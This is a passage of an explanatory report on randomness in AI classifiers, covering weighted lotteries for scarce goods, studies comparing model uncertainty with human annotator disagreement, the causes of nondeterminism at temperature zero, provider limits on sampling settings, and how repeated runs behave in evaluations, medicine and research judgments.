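A language model that samples its answers also gives Juan a chance, as a lottery would. Creel and Hellman consider adding randomness to a single algorithm better than rejecting the same people everywhere, but they prefer an ensemble because at least one classifier chose each person it selects, which gives the employer a reason for selecting her.

When a model samples its answer, its scores and the temperature determine the odds, and nobody has set those odds to match the strength of anyone's claim. Suppose a model wrongly gives a qualified applicant only a 1% chance of an interview. If ten employers each sample an answer from it, all ten will reject her about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). If each employer instead used a lottery designed to give her even odds, all ten would reject her about once in a thousand times.

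Running one model many times is also a poor substitute for consulting different models. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that when copies of the same model answered forecasting questions, their errors were so strongly correlated that ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Raising the temperature may not help much either, since Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which it failed to produce the kind of variety needed.

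An institution that designs a lottery can exclude clear cases from it. A model whose answers are sampled will still get a clear case wrong about once in fifty runs, even if it gives the correct answer a 98% probability. The institution can also allow each person only one draw, publish the odds beforehand and keep the random number so that an auditor can check the result. A developer could log a sampled model's draws too, but an auditor couldn't tell from the log why those odds were right.

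Jain and colleagues also reject human inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery, for a similar reason. Inconsistent decisions spread outcomes across more people, but prejudice can still concentrate the bad ones on marginalised groups.

Making a decision by lottery doesn't require a random classifier, because separate software can decide who enters the draw and pick the winner.

### Accuracy, scarcity and responsibility

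The most obvious objection is that lotteries lower expected accuracy. Jain and colleagues accept that this happens when claims are known, and that the loss grows as places become scarcer. They reply that respecting claims is worth something too, and that a partial lottery can buy a lot of it cheaply. In one of their simulations with at least three institutions, a 2% loss of expected benefit reduced the share of people excluded everywhere by more than 20%. They also suggest that the loss may be illusory when the scores are uncertain. That is convincing for two models that perform equally well, as with Alice and Juan, but less so when calibrated scores really do separate people. An institution can measure the loss on its own past cases before it decides. (Random choice can also help an institution learn about people it would otherwise reject, which is a separate argument for it.)

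Weighted lotteries can also give a good to someone with a very weak claim. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagined a medicine that could save either one patient's life or another patient's finger, and objected that it would be very unfair for the second patient to win it. Jain and colleagues respond with the partial lottery, which does not draw lots between claims this unequal.

The argument from claims applies only when something is scarce. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice because a court must judge each defendant on the facts of their case, not in comparison with other defendants. The same reasoning covers diagnosis, since diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent a doctor from diagnosing the next correctly. A hospital with one intensive-care bed for two patients does face scarcity, but it still shouldn't diagnose either patient at random.

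By this test, the harassment post is a poor candidate for a lottery. The platform can leave up every post that deserves to stay, so no user's claim competes with another's. But moderators' time is scarce. If 10,000 close cases arrive each day and moderators can review only 1,000, the platform could choose which cases to review by lottery, perhaps with better odds for users who could lose their accounts. Creel and Hellman's concern about exclusion could also apply if every major platform used the same model and removed the same community's posts.

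A lottery may also help officials avoid responsibility by letting them blame rejections on the draw. Creel and Hellman discuss a related complaint, that anyone who denies a person something important should have a reason. They reply that an institution can have a reason for using a lottery, such as believing it is the fairest way to share out jobs. That reason explains the method to a rejected applicant, but someone still has to defend the odds and the rule for who could enter. If the lottery's weights come from a model that marks down older applicants, for example, those applicants will have worse odds at every institution that uses it.

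Critics of Broome add that nobody can measure the strength of a claim precisely enough to set such odds. Jain and colleagues answer that every allocation method has this problem, including a fixed ranking, which also depends on someone's choice of what to measure.

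## Whether a model's variability matches human uncertainty

A classifier reproduces human disagreement only if its answers are divided on the same cases as people's, and to the same degree. A model that outputs Yes for the harassment post in 60% of runs matches the reviewers on that post, but it might also output Yes in 60% of runs for a post that 95 of 100 reviewers call a violation. Researchers therefore compare models with people over hundreds of cases. In most of these tests, a model's uncertainty rises with human disagreement, but only weakly.

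### Two ways to measure the match

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested 60 combinations of model and prompt on two measures.

The first, variance correlation, measures whether the model is divided on the same cases as people. If a share p of people say Yes, the variance of their votes is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and zero for a unanimous vote. The researchers calculate this variance for the people and for the model on every case, then correlate the two sets of values.

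The second measure, distributional alignment, is the average absolute difference between the model's and the humans' Yes shares, so lower values mean a closer match. With two categories, it equals the total variation distance that Baan and colleagues used.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other:

| | Reviewers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes share, post 1 | 60% | 40% | 80% |
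| Yes share, post 2 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Yes share, post 3 | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Variance correlation | | 1.00 | −0.96 |
| Average difference | | 40 points | 13 points |

Model A correctly ranks the three posts by how much they divide the reviewers, but it gets the majority wrong on all of them. Model B is fairly close to the reviewers' split on every post, but it ranks the most disputed post as the clearest. A platform could use Model A if it only wants to know which posts need a second reviewer, but Model B would be better for reporting the split.

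### Asking for the split and counting runs

Ni and colleagues used five datasets: one of hate speech from the social network Gab, one of people's preferences between chatbot answers, and three of Reddit comments labelled for positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. From each, they took 1,000 random cases with at least four human votes, and 200 cases on which at least a third of the annotators had dissented. The models ranged in size from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

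The researchers obtained the model's distribution by asking it what share of annotators would say Yes, or by sampling ten answers and counting them. They compared the two methods in 120 matched pairs, leaving out the largest model because sampling from it cost too much. Asking for the share gave a better variance correlation in 95% of pairs and a smaller average difference in 92.5%. On the most divided cases, it gave a smaller average difference in 98% of pairs. Sampling was better at predicting the majority label, with asking for the share doing better only 28% of the time.

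However, the difference between the two prompts' questions probably explains part of the result. In the sampling prompt, the question was which label most annotators would choose. A model that correctly estimated a 60/40 split in favor of Yes should answer Yes all ten times, and would be scored as if it had predicted no disagreement. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about sampling a model's own judgment of the post. It does show that developers who sample ten answers to find the likely majority label should not also use the count of each label to estimate how annotators split.

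In *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) asked small open models for their own answers to 38 opinion questions from the American pollster Pew Research Center, each with at least 5,079 respondents. They compared eight measures of the models' uncertainty with the spread of the public's answers. The entropy of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched best overall, but it matched less well in the larger models. The probability of each answer, and how much that probability varied when the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network, matched better in the larger models.

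For most of the models, self-ratings of "best" or "worst" for an answer did not reach the study's threshold for a meaningful match, a correlation of 0.3. This need not conflict with the success of stated probabilities in the study by Ni and colleagues, because rating your own answer is a different task from predicting how other people will vote. Reaching the threshold would also be weak evidence of a match. With 38 questions, chance alone produces a correlation at least 0.3 from zero about 7% of the time, and the researchers tried eight measures on several models. A formula that combined several of the measures did better, with a correlation of about 0.5 on questions not used to fit it. Most of the measures require token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

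### Reasoning models on the most divided cases

Ni and colleagues also compared five reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models derived from it, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On the random cases, neither type was clearly better at matching the votes. On the most divided cases, the reasoning model came closer to the human split in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons.

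The table gives the average difference from the human split on the divided cases, across all five model sizes, when the prompt contained no examples. The last column is for ModernBERT, a much smaller text classifier that the researchers trained on human votes.

| | Chat model, direct answer | Chat model, told to reason first | Reasoning model | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preference | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.094 |
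| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.138 |

Telling a chat model to reason first helped on all five datasets, so writing out intermediate steps was not in itself harmful. The reasoning models did worse than the chat models told to reason first every time. They did better than chat models that answered directly on four of the five datasets, but only on hate speech when the prompt included five examples of human votes.

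None of the language models did well here. If between a third and a half of people dissent, a program that always answers 50% is never off by more than 0.167. Every average error for the language models in the table is larger than that, which suggests that they often predicted a lopsided vote where people had split almost evenly.

To find out why the reasoning models struggled, the researchers read 40 cases where DeepSeek-R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, made very different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's reasoning focused on the written guideline and treated it as a rule that everyone would apply the same way. For example, if a post contained no slur or profanity, R1 typically predicted that nobody would call it hate speech. V3's reasoning more often covered how people from different backgrounds might react. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics and coding, where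 answers are right or wrong, encourages R1's approach. Their explanation is plausible, but the sample is small and they did not test it by changing the training.

Making the reasoning models think for longer rarely helped. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a similar 2026 finding that long reasoning mainly determines the final answer and does little to improve the predicted distribution. These findings are compatible with the low calibration error that Michael and colleagues found for reasoning models on life expectancy, because predicting a fact differs from predicting votes.

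### Small models trained on human votes

Ni and colleagues trained ModernBERT and a similar model, DeBERTa, to predict the share of Yes votes, using 1,250 to 2,000 cases per task. On the random hate-speech cases, DeBERTa reached a variance correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best language model. It also beat every language model on the three emotion datasets.

The exception was chatbot preference, where DeBERTa's variance correlation was 0.02 and the best language model's was 0.23. ModernBERT's was 0.003, although the table shows that it came very close to the human split on the divided cases. It probably gave middling predictions for nearly every pair of chatbot answers, which is accurate when people are evenly split. A developer who looked only at the divided cases would wrongly conclude that ModernBERT could recognise disagreement.

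Training on votes can also improve a model's match with people without teaching it much about disagreement. Groot and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-IT to predict people's next words, using either all the human answers for each passage or only the most common one. Training on only the most common answer reduced the model's distance from the human guesses about 80% as much as training on all the answers did, so most of the improvement came from learning which answer people favoured.

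### When the instructions change

A model's answers also vary when a developer rewords the prompt. This variation might count as human-like if people react to the same rewording in the same way. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) tested this by giving people and models the same altered instructions.

The study used four tasks: rating how offensive a text is, rating how polite it is, detecting irony and identifying emotions. Five open models answered each combination of text and prompt 100 times, at a temperature of 0.6. People did only the offensiveness and emotion tasks, on about a tenth of the texts, with ten versions of the instructions for each task. Ten people rated each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of a task.

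The researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far each change shifted the answers. It is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For people, the researchers also tested whether the shift was larger than chance would explain. In the table, "moved" means the shift was larger than chance would explain, and the numbers are the range across the five models.

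| Change to the instructions | Offensiveness: people | Offensiveness: models | Emotion: people | Emotion: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different set of labels | moved | 0.35–0.57 | moved | 0.35–0.48 |
| Definitions added | moved | 0.16–0.33 | no clear shift | 0.08–0.13 |
| Request for a confidence score | moved | 0.19–0.43 | no clear shift | 0.09–0.22 |
| Labels in another order | moved | 0.18–0.48 | no clear shift | 0.12–0.25 |
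| Typing errors in the labels | no clear shift | 0.09–0.51 | moved | 0.14–0.35 |
| Labels in capitals | no clear shift | 0.11–0.45 | no clear shift | 0.04–0.20 |
| "Be careful with your answer" | no clear shift | 0.04–0.15 | moved | 0.04–0.09 |
| One conjunction changed | no clear shift | 0.03–0.10 | no clear shift | 0.02–0.04 |

Changing the set of labels affected both people and models on both tasks. Putting the labels in capitals strongly affected some models but had no clear effect on people in either task. On the emotion task, a request to be careful affected people but had little effect on the models.

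According to the paper's abstract, typing errors and reversed label order affect people less than models. The tests on people only partly support this, since reversing the labels changed people's offensiveness ratings and misspelling them changed their emotion ratings. These results are also uncertain, because the statistical test treats all the ratings as independent although each person rated 20 texts. A few unusually strict raters in one group could therefore look like an effect of the instructions.

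It is hard to compare the size of the human and model shifts. Changing the instructions produced an average divergence of 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but the human figure includes a lot of chance variation because it compares two different groups of ten people. The human divergence also varied little from one instruction change to another (a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.14 for the models). Much of the 0.32 would probably remain if both groups had received identical instructions, but the study did not include that comparison.

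Its results allow a rough check of how closely the models matched people. The divergence between the models' answers and people's ranged from about 0.40 to 0.66, depending on the model, task and instructions. Two groups of people given different instructions usually diverged from each other by less than that, even though small group sizes inflate the divergence between people. Llama-3.3-70B reacted least to changes in the prompt, but its answers on offensiveness were further from people's than those of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Making a classifier less sensitive to wording therefore does not necessarily bring its answers closer to the distribution of human answers.

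### Tests on newer models

Newer models have since replaced all of those in the 2025 studies. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two smaller commercial models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two open ones. The researchers asked each model directly for the emotion in 2,000 Reddit comments, and sampled 40 answers per comment at four temperatures. Because the models gave their own labels instead of predicting the majority's, this avoids the problem with the earlier study's sampling prompt.

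The match was still weak. Across comments, the correlation between the entropy of a model's answers and the entropy of the human votes was 0.23 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on labels from the same collection, it was 0.47. Only three to five people had labelled each comment, so the human entropies were imprecise and no model could have reached a correlation of 1. But RoBERTa's result shows that a closer match was possible than GPT-5.4-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved.

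Suppose a platform sends the fifth of its cases on which the model is least certain to a second reviewer. If model and human uncertainty both follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.23, the reviewer will see about 30% of the most disputed fifth of cases. That share would be a little over 40% if the correlation were 0.47, and 20% if the platform chose cases at random.

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 moved GPT-5.4-mini's answers slightly closer to the human distribution on average, but the correlation stayed at 0.21. A higher temperature makes a model's answers more varied on easy and hard cases alike, so it can increase total variation without concentrating it on the comments people disagree about.

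Part of the mismatch was plain error. Even on comments where all annotators agreed, the language models' average divergence from the human votes ranged from 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa. The language models matched people best on emotions that a text tends to name openly, such as gratitude and love, and worst on those that depend on context, such as approval and realisation.

Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, found similarly weak links between model and human uncertainty in 13 open models that can process images. The task was to judge whether a sentence followed from a caption, and then whether it followed from the photograph the caption described. Five people judged both versions of 225 items and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The researchers took each model's uncertainty directly from its internal scores for the three possible answers.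 The median correlation with human uncertainty was 0.24 for captions and 0.15 for photographs.

The confidence ratings show why these correlations might stay low even for a good model. For captions, people's average confidence was 5.4 when all five agreed and 4.7 when they split three to two. So even when people disagreed, they were on average still fairly sure of their answers, like the hypothetical 100 reviewers who are all certain but vote 60/40. A model that becomes less certain only when the evidence seems weak will miss disagreements between people who each find the evidence clear.

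In content moderation, *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that all the models it tested became less certain as annotators disagreed more. However, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones and further from the human labels. Ni and colleagues had found that larger models were usually better at predicting disagreement, though the benefit was smaller on the most divided cases and some datasets showed the opposite. Developers therefore can't assume that a larger model's uncertainty will be closer to the reviewers'.

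### Different models instead of repeated runs

Disagreement between different models seems to be a better sign of a disputed case. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated yes/no classification tasks from 14 political-science studies, using 100 texts from each. The coders were 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and the three researchers, who worked separately, using the same written rules. The models disagreed mostly on the texts that also divided the researchers. All but one older model agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

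When the researchers clarified a vague set of rules, people agreed more with each other and with the models. This supports the researchers' explanation that ambiguity in the texts and rules contributes to both kinds of disagreement. GPT-5.5 had helped write the rules, which might have made them easier for models to follow, but the main findings also held for three studies with their original, more detailed rules.

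The models have to differ enough from one another for their answers to vary. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers first told models to imitate individual experts, using the experts' own writing, but the answers barely varied. Answers from different providers' models varied much more. When the researchers compared GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 825 expert-labelled statements, accuracy was lower where the three models disagreed.

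A platform could apply this to the harassment post by running the post once through models from several providers instead of ten times through one model. But a handful of models gives only a coarse estimate of the split, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models from different companies make many of the same errors.

### What a changing answer shows

Suppose a classifier answers Yes to the harassment post in six runs out of ten. Reviewers are somewhat more likely to disagree about this post than about one that always gets the same answer. The split is enough to justify a second look, but not to report that 60% of reviewers would say Yes. The answers may also vary for reasons unrelated to the post, including how the provider runs the model. A developer can check for some of these by changing the capitalization or order of the labels and seeing whether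 the count changes.

It is less safe to infer from a classifier's stable answers that human reviewers agree. If the classifier answers Yes ten times out of ten, the reviewers may be unanimous, but they may also be split 60/40, with the model reliably picking the majority's side. Training that rewards a single right answer pushes a model towards this behaviour. A platform that removed human review from every case with a stable answer would stop reviewing some cases on which its reviewers disagree.

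None of these studies collected the evidence needed to support the stronger claim that a model is uncertain in the way people are. Every study compared its models with groups of people who each judged a given version of a case once. A direct test would check whether a model's answers change between runs on the same posts where individual reviewers change their minds. The studies also did not compare repeated runs of the strongest reasoning models of 2026 with the votes of a large panel.

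## Why identical inputs get different answers, and what stops it

Atil and colleagues found that a model often produces different text from the same input even at a temperature of zero, where it always takes its most probable next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines published in September 2025, gives the fullest explanation. It traces the problem to rounding, combined with changes in the number of requests a server handles at once.

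### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model with a limited number of significant digits. Thinking Machines gives the example of an imaginary format that keeps only three. The numbers 1230 and 23.4 both fit, but their sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the computer stores 1250.

The rounding error depends on the order in which the computer adds numbers. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1230, the first sum is 1234, which it stores as 1230. The same happens with the other two 4s, so the total is 1230. If it adds the three 4s first, it gets 12, and 1230 + 12 is 1242, which it stores as 1240.

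Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem. In ordinary Python arithmetic, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines also took eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, shuffled them 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny. A language model computes every token's score through long series of additions, so changing their order can shift the score slightly.

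### How other people's requests change the order

Some programs for graphics chips (GPUs) divide a sum among many cores and add up the partial results in whatever order the cores finish. This is a common explanation for why identical inputs get different answers, but according to Thinking Machines, a language model generating text normally uses no such programs. When the company's researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, all the results were identical.

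The order of the additions changes with the server's workload. A server processes requests from several users together, in a batch. If the batch is large, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. If it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The order can also depend on whether the server processes a long prompt all at once or in pieces.

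A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would give the same answers. But a platform that submits the harassment post at noon and again at midnight can't control how many other people are using the server. Their requests affect the platform's answer only by changing the size of the batch. Servers that use other kinds of chips have the same problem.

At a temperature of zero, a slight shift in the scores changes the output only if the two most probable tokens are almost tied. If "Yes" has a score of 2.0001 and "No" has 2.0000, a shift of 0.0002 towards "No" changes the answer. The harassment post's 60/40 split corresponds to a gap of 0.405, about 2,000 times as large as that shift. Rounding can therefore be very unlikely to change the answer on a case that divides reviewers, if the model gives only a one-word label.

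Longer outputs are more likely to vary between runs, because any token may be a near-tie, and one different token changes the input for all the tokens after it. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, a one-token label would change in 0.1% of runs, but a chain of 1,000 tokens would change somewhere in about 63% of runs (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). This matters for reasoning models, which produce such a chain before giving their label.

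Thinking Machines measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model, by asking it 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at a temperature of zero. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

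### What the fix does and what it costs

The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Three operations in the network involve long sums and need changing: matrix multiplication, normalisation (which rescales the network's numbers) and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens).

For normalisation and matrix multiplication, the software can divide the work the same way for every batch, though this makes small batches somewhat slower. Attention is harder, because on a long text it is slow unless several cores share the sum. Standard software chooses the number of pieces that will keep the cores busy, so it might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four pieces of 250 one time and a different number the next. The repeatable version fixes the size of the pieces instead. With a size of 256, it always divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces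 of 256 and one of 232.

With these changes, all 1,000 runs of the Feynman prompt gave the same text. To measure the slowdown, Thinking Machines timed 1,000 requests to a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. Each answer was about 100 tokens long, and the server ran vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models.

| Set-up | Time for 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Standard vLLM | 26 seconds |
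| Repeatable, first version | 55 seconds |
| Repeatable, with faster attention | 42 seconds |

The better of the two repeatable versions took about 60% longer than the standard one. Thinking Machines had not tried hard to optimise it, so 60% is not a lower limit on the slowdown. The company released a library of the modified operations and a demonstration that runs on vLLM, although the first release left out part of the work on attention. A platform that runs an open model on its own machines can use this approach, but a customer of a closed model has to rely on the provider to do so.

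Even then, the guarantee covers only an unchanged system. The same calculation can give a different result on another type of GPU or software version, so a platform that upgrades its servers should rerun some old cases to see whether any labels have changed.

### Whether the label changes too

Different texts need not mean different labels. Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace, for example, are correct.

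*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) instead counted verdicts from two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judges. Each judge saw two answers to the same task and had to say which was better or declare a tie. A judge's flip rate on a task is the share of runs that did not give its most common verdict. If a judge prefers the first answer in six runs out of ten and the second in four, its flip rate is 40%. The measure doesn't depend on which verdict is right.

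| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate at temperature 1 | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate at temperature 1 | 4% | 6% |
| Tasks with a flip rate above 20% at temperature 1 | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |
| Average flip rate at temperature 0 | 2.8% | 7.9% |

Most of the instability at temperature 1 came from a minority of tasks, so the medians are much lower than the averages. Setting the temperature to zero removed about four-fifths of the instability for GPT-4o-mini, but less than half for GPT-4.1-mini. At zero, GPT-4.1-mini still gave inconsistent verdicts on seven of the 29 tasks, with a flip rate of 50% on one of them.

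Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's systems, including batching and rounding. Another possible cause is the order of the two answers. The study randomized it on each run, so the inputs were not always identical, and a judge sensitive to order could change its verdict even on a perfectly repeatable server. The 50% flip rate is about what such a judge would produce on a close comparison.

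The sample was also small, with only 29 tasks, so the 95% confidence interval for each judge's average at temperature 1 runs from about 8% to 20%. The study ran each comparison 50 times at temperature 1 but only 10 times at temperature 0, and 10 runs can easily miss a rare flip.

The comparisons were deliberately close, with both answers averaging above 9 out of 10 when the judges rated them separately. Flip rates would probably be lower on a typical mix of clear and difficult cases. For a moderation platform, these flip rates are more relevant to disputed posts than to the whole queue.

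### What users of closed models can still set

Setting the temperature to zero has never guaranteed identical answers from Anthropic's models. In *Method*, the reference page for the setting in one of its software kits, Anthropic warns that even at 0.0 the results "will not be fully deterministic". Several newer models no longer offer the setting.

The change came with Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform* update log, that model and its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, return an error if a request sets the temperature, top_p or top_k to anything but the default. Top_k limits the model to the k most probable tokens, and top_p limits it to the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Setting top_k to 1 would have the same effect as a temperature of zero, so blocking only the temperature would have left a way around the restriction.

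Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* show that the restriction has since reached the company's cheaper models.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Request with a custom temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February | apparently accepted |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | error |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | error |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | error |
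| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | can return an error |

The entry for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is an inference. According to a note of 3 November, text from that model may lack Anthropic's watermark if the request used a custom temperature, which implies that the model still accepts one.

Of these, Claude Haiku 5.5 matters most for classification because Anthropic designed it for high-volume work. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the sampling settings and steer the model through the prompt. A clearer prompt can make one label more likely, but it can't turn off sampling.

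Intermediaries can hide the restriction. OpenRouter, for example, ignores a custom temperature for Claude Opus 4.7 instead of returning an error, so a developer who sets the temperature to zero may wrongly believe the setting took effect.

At OpenAI, the restriction applies only while a model is reasoning. Pramana, a third-party tool that sends requests to several providers' models, reports that OpenAI's earlier reasoning models o1 and o3 also reject temperature and random-seed settings. The tool then repeats the request without them and logs a warning. Even where a provider accepts a seed, fixing it controls only the random draws, and the probabilities behind them can still shift with batch size.

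Developers can still choose how much a model reasons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has five effort levels, from low to max, and a setting that turns off reasoning before the answer. Turning reasoning off leaves less text in which runs can diverge, but the model may get difficult cases wrong more often. Claude Opus 5.5 always reasons, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, and developers can only adjust the effort.

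For classification, Anthropic's guides suggest giving the model a field with a fixed list of permitted values. This stops it from answering "Probably a violation" when the software expects Yes or No, but the model can still choose Yes on one run and No on the next.

A platform can get repeatable labels from any model, without the provider's help, by saving the model's first answer to each text and reusing it whenever the identical text comes back. However, the saved label is still a single random draw. If the model answers Yes to a post 60% of the time and No 40% of the time, the platform has a 40% chance of saving No permanently. A user who adds a full stop to the post also gets a new draw, unless the platform removes such differences before looking up the text.

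### When temperature zero distorts a measurement

Developers also set the temperature to zero when they test a model, to remove random variation from its score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, advises against this because lowering the temperature can convert this variation into a kind that repeating the test can't reduce, and can change the average score.

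Miller's first example is a test made up of true-or-false questions. Let x be the probability that the model answers a particular question correctly at temperature 1, and suppose that x is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. If the model answers each question once, the variance of its score on a question has two parts:

variance = Var(x) + average of x(1 − x) = 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4

The first part exists because some questions are harder than others. The second comes from the random choice of answer, and averaging K runs per question divides it by K. With many runs, the total falls towards 1/12. A developer who can read the token probabilities can reach that value in a single run by using x itself as the score.

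At temperature zero, the model is always right on questions where x is above 0.5 and always wrong on the rest. This removes the random part of the variance, but half the questions now score 0 and half score 1, which raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Running the test again no longer helps because it gives the same scores.

| Method | Variance per question | Standard error on 100 questions |
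|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, one run | 1/4 | 5.0 points |
| Temperature 1, two runs | 1/6 | 4.1 points |
| Temperature 1, four runs | 1/8 | 3.5 points |
| Temperature 1, token probabilities | 1/12 | 2.9 points |
| Temperature 0, any number of runs | 1/4 | 5.0 points |

The standard error measures how much the score would change with a different sample of questions. A score that is the same on every run at temperature 0 is no more precise an estimate than the score from a single run at temperature 1, though a developer may mistake its consistency for precision.

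In Miller's second example, x is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so the average score at temperature 1 is 67%. Three-quarters of the questions have an x above 0.5, and the model gets all of these right at temperature zero, which raises its score to 75%. The variance between questions rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16.

The right score depends on how the platform will use the model. If it runs the classifier at temperature zero, the right score is 75%, and Miller makes an exception for people who want to study the model at the new temperature. If the deployed model samples its answers, as the newest Claude models do, 75% is too optimistic.

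The same bias can affect estimates of how common violations are. Suppose a platform has 1,000 posts like the harassment post, each with a calibrated 60% probability of breaking the rule. At temperature zero, the classifier labels all 1,000 as violations, when about 600 are. Sampled labels would give a total close to 600, although many of the individual labels would be wrong. A platform that can read the probabilities can add them up to estimate the total.

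### Reworded prompts and retired models

A perfectly repeatable classifier can still change its answer when a developer rewords the instructions. Yagubyan reworded a prompt without changing its meaning and compared the two versions on ten tasks, with 20 runs per prompt for each judge. The most common verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and task. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the comparisons were close.

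A platform also cannot keep a closed model forever. Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, is due to retire on 30 November 2026. A platform that uses it must move to another model, which may label the same posts differently.

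## Repeated runs in medicine, law and other expert judgments

Models also give stable but wrong answers to questions that call for expert judgment. In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) measured how often ChatGPT does this. They took 719 hypotheses from 127 articles in nine marketing and management journals and asked whether each was true. An answer counted as correct if it matched the article's finding. They tested each hypothesis ten times on GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and ten times on GPT-5 mini in mid-2025, always with the same prompt.

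| | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76.5% | 80% |
| Hypotheses right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Hypotheses with the same answer all ten times | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Correct answers on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |

The 2025 model gave identical answers in all ten runs on about 87% of the hypotheses. It was always right on 73% and always wrong on 13.9%, or about 100 hypotheses. Those 100 produced about 70% of all its wrong answers, so removing every contradiction between runs would have left most of its errors in place. PsyPost's *artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts* mistakenly reported the 73% as the share of identical answers.

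GPT-5 mini made most of its errors by accepting unsupported hypotheses, which it recognised only 16.4% of the time. Given its overall accuracy of 80%, at least 76% of the hypotheses must have been supported. A program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 76% and given the same answers on every run. Cicek and his co-authors put the model's accuracy at 60% after adjusting for chance, but their baseline was a coin toss, which is easier to beat than that program.

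As noted in the paper, a published result can also be mistaken, so some of the "wrong" answers may be right. GPT-5 mini is a small model from 2025, and later studies in medicine and law include similar tests of stronger models.

### Medical triage and diagnosis

Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 cases from people who had described their symptoms in an online community. For each case, two physicians had agreed on the right advice: emergency care, a non-urgent appointment or self-care. The researchers ran each model ten times on each case at a temperature of 1. The most accurate model, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall.

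Two of the models failed in very different ways.

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| Cases always right | 18 | 21 |
| Cases sometimes right | 5 | 20 |
| Cases never right | 22 | 4 |
| Correct answers | 45% | 69% |
| Share of wrong answers that fell on cases it never got right | 89% | 29% |

The reasoning model o4-mini-high changed its answer between repeated runs on four times as many cases as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it was far more accurate. A hospital that chose between the two models by how consistent their answers were would pick the less accurate one.

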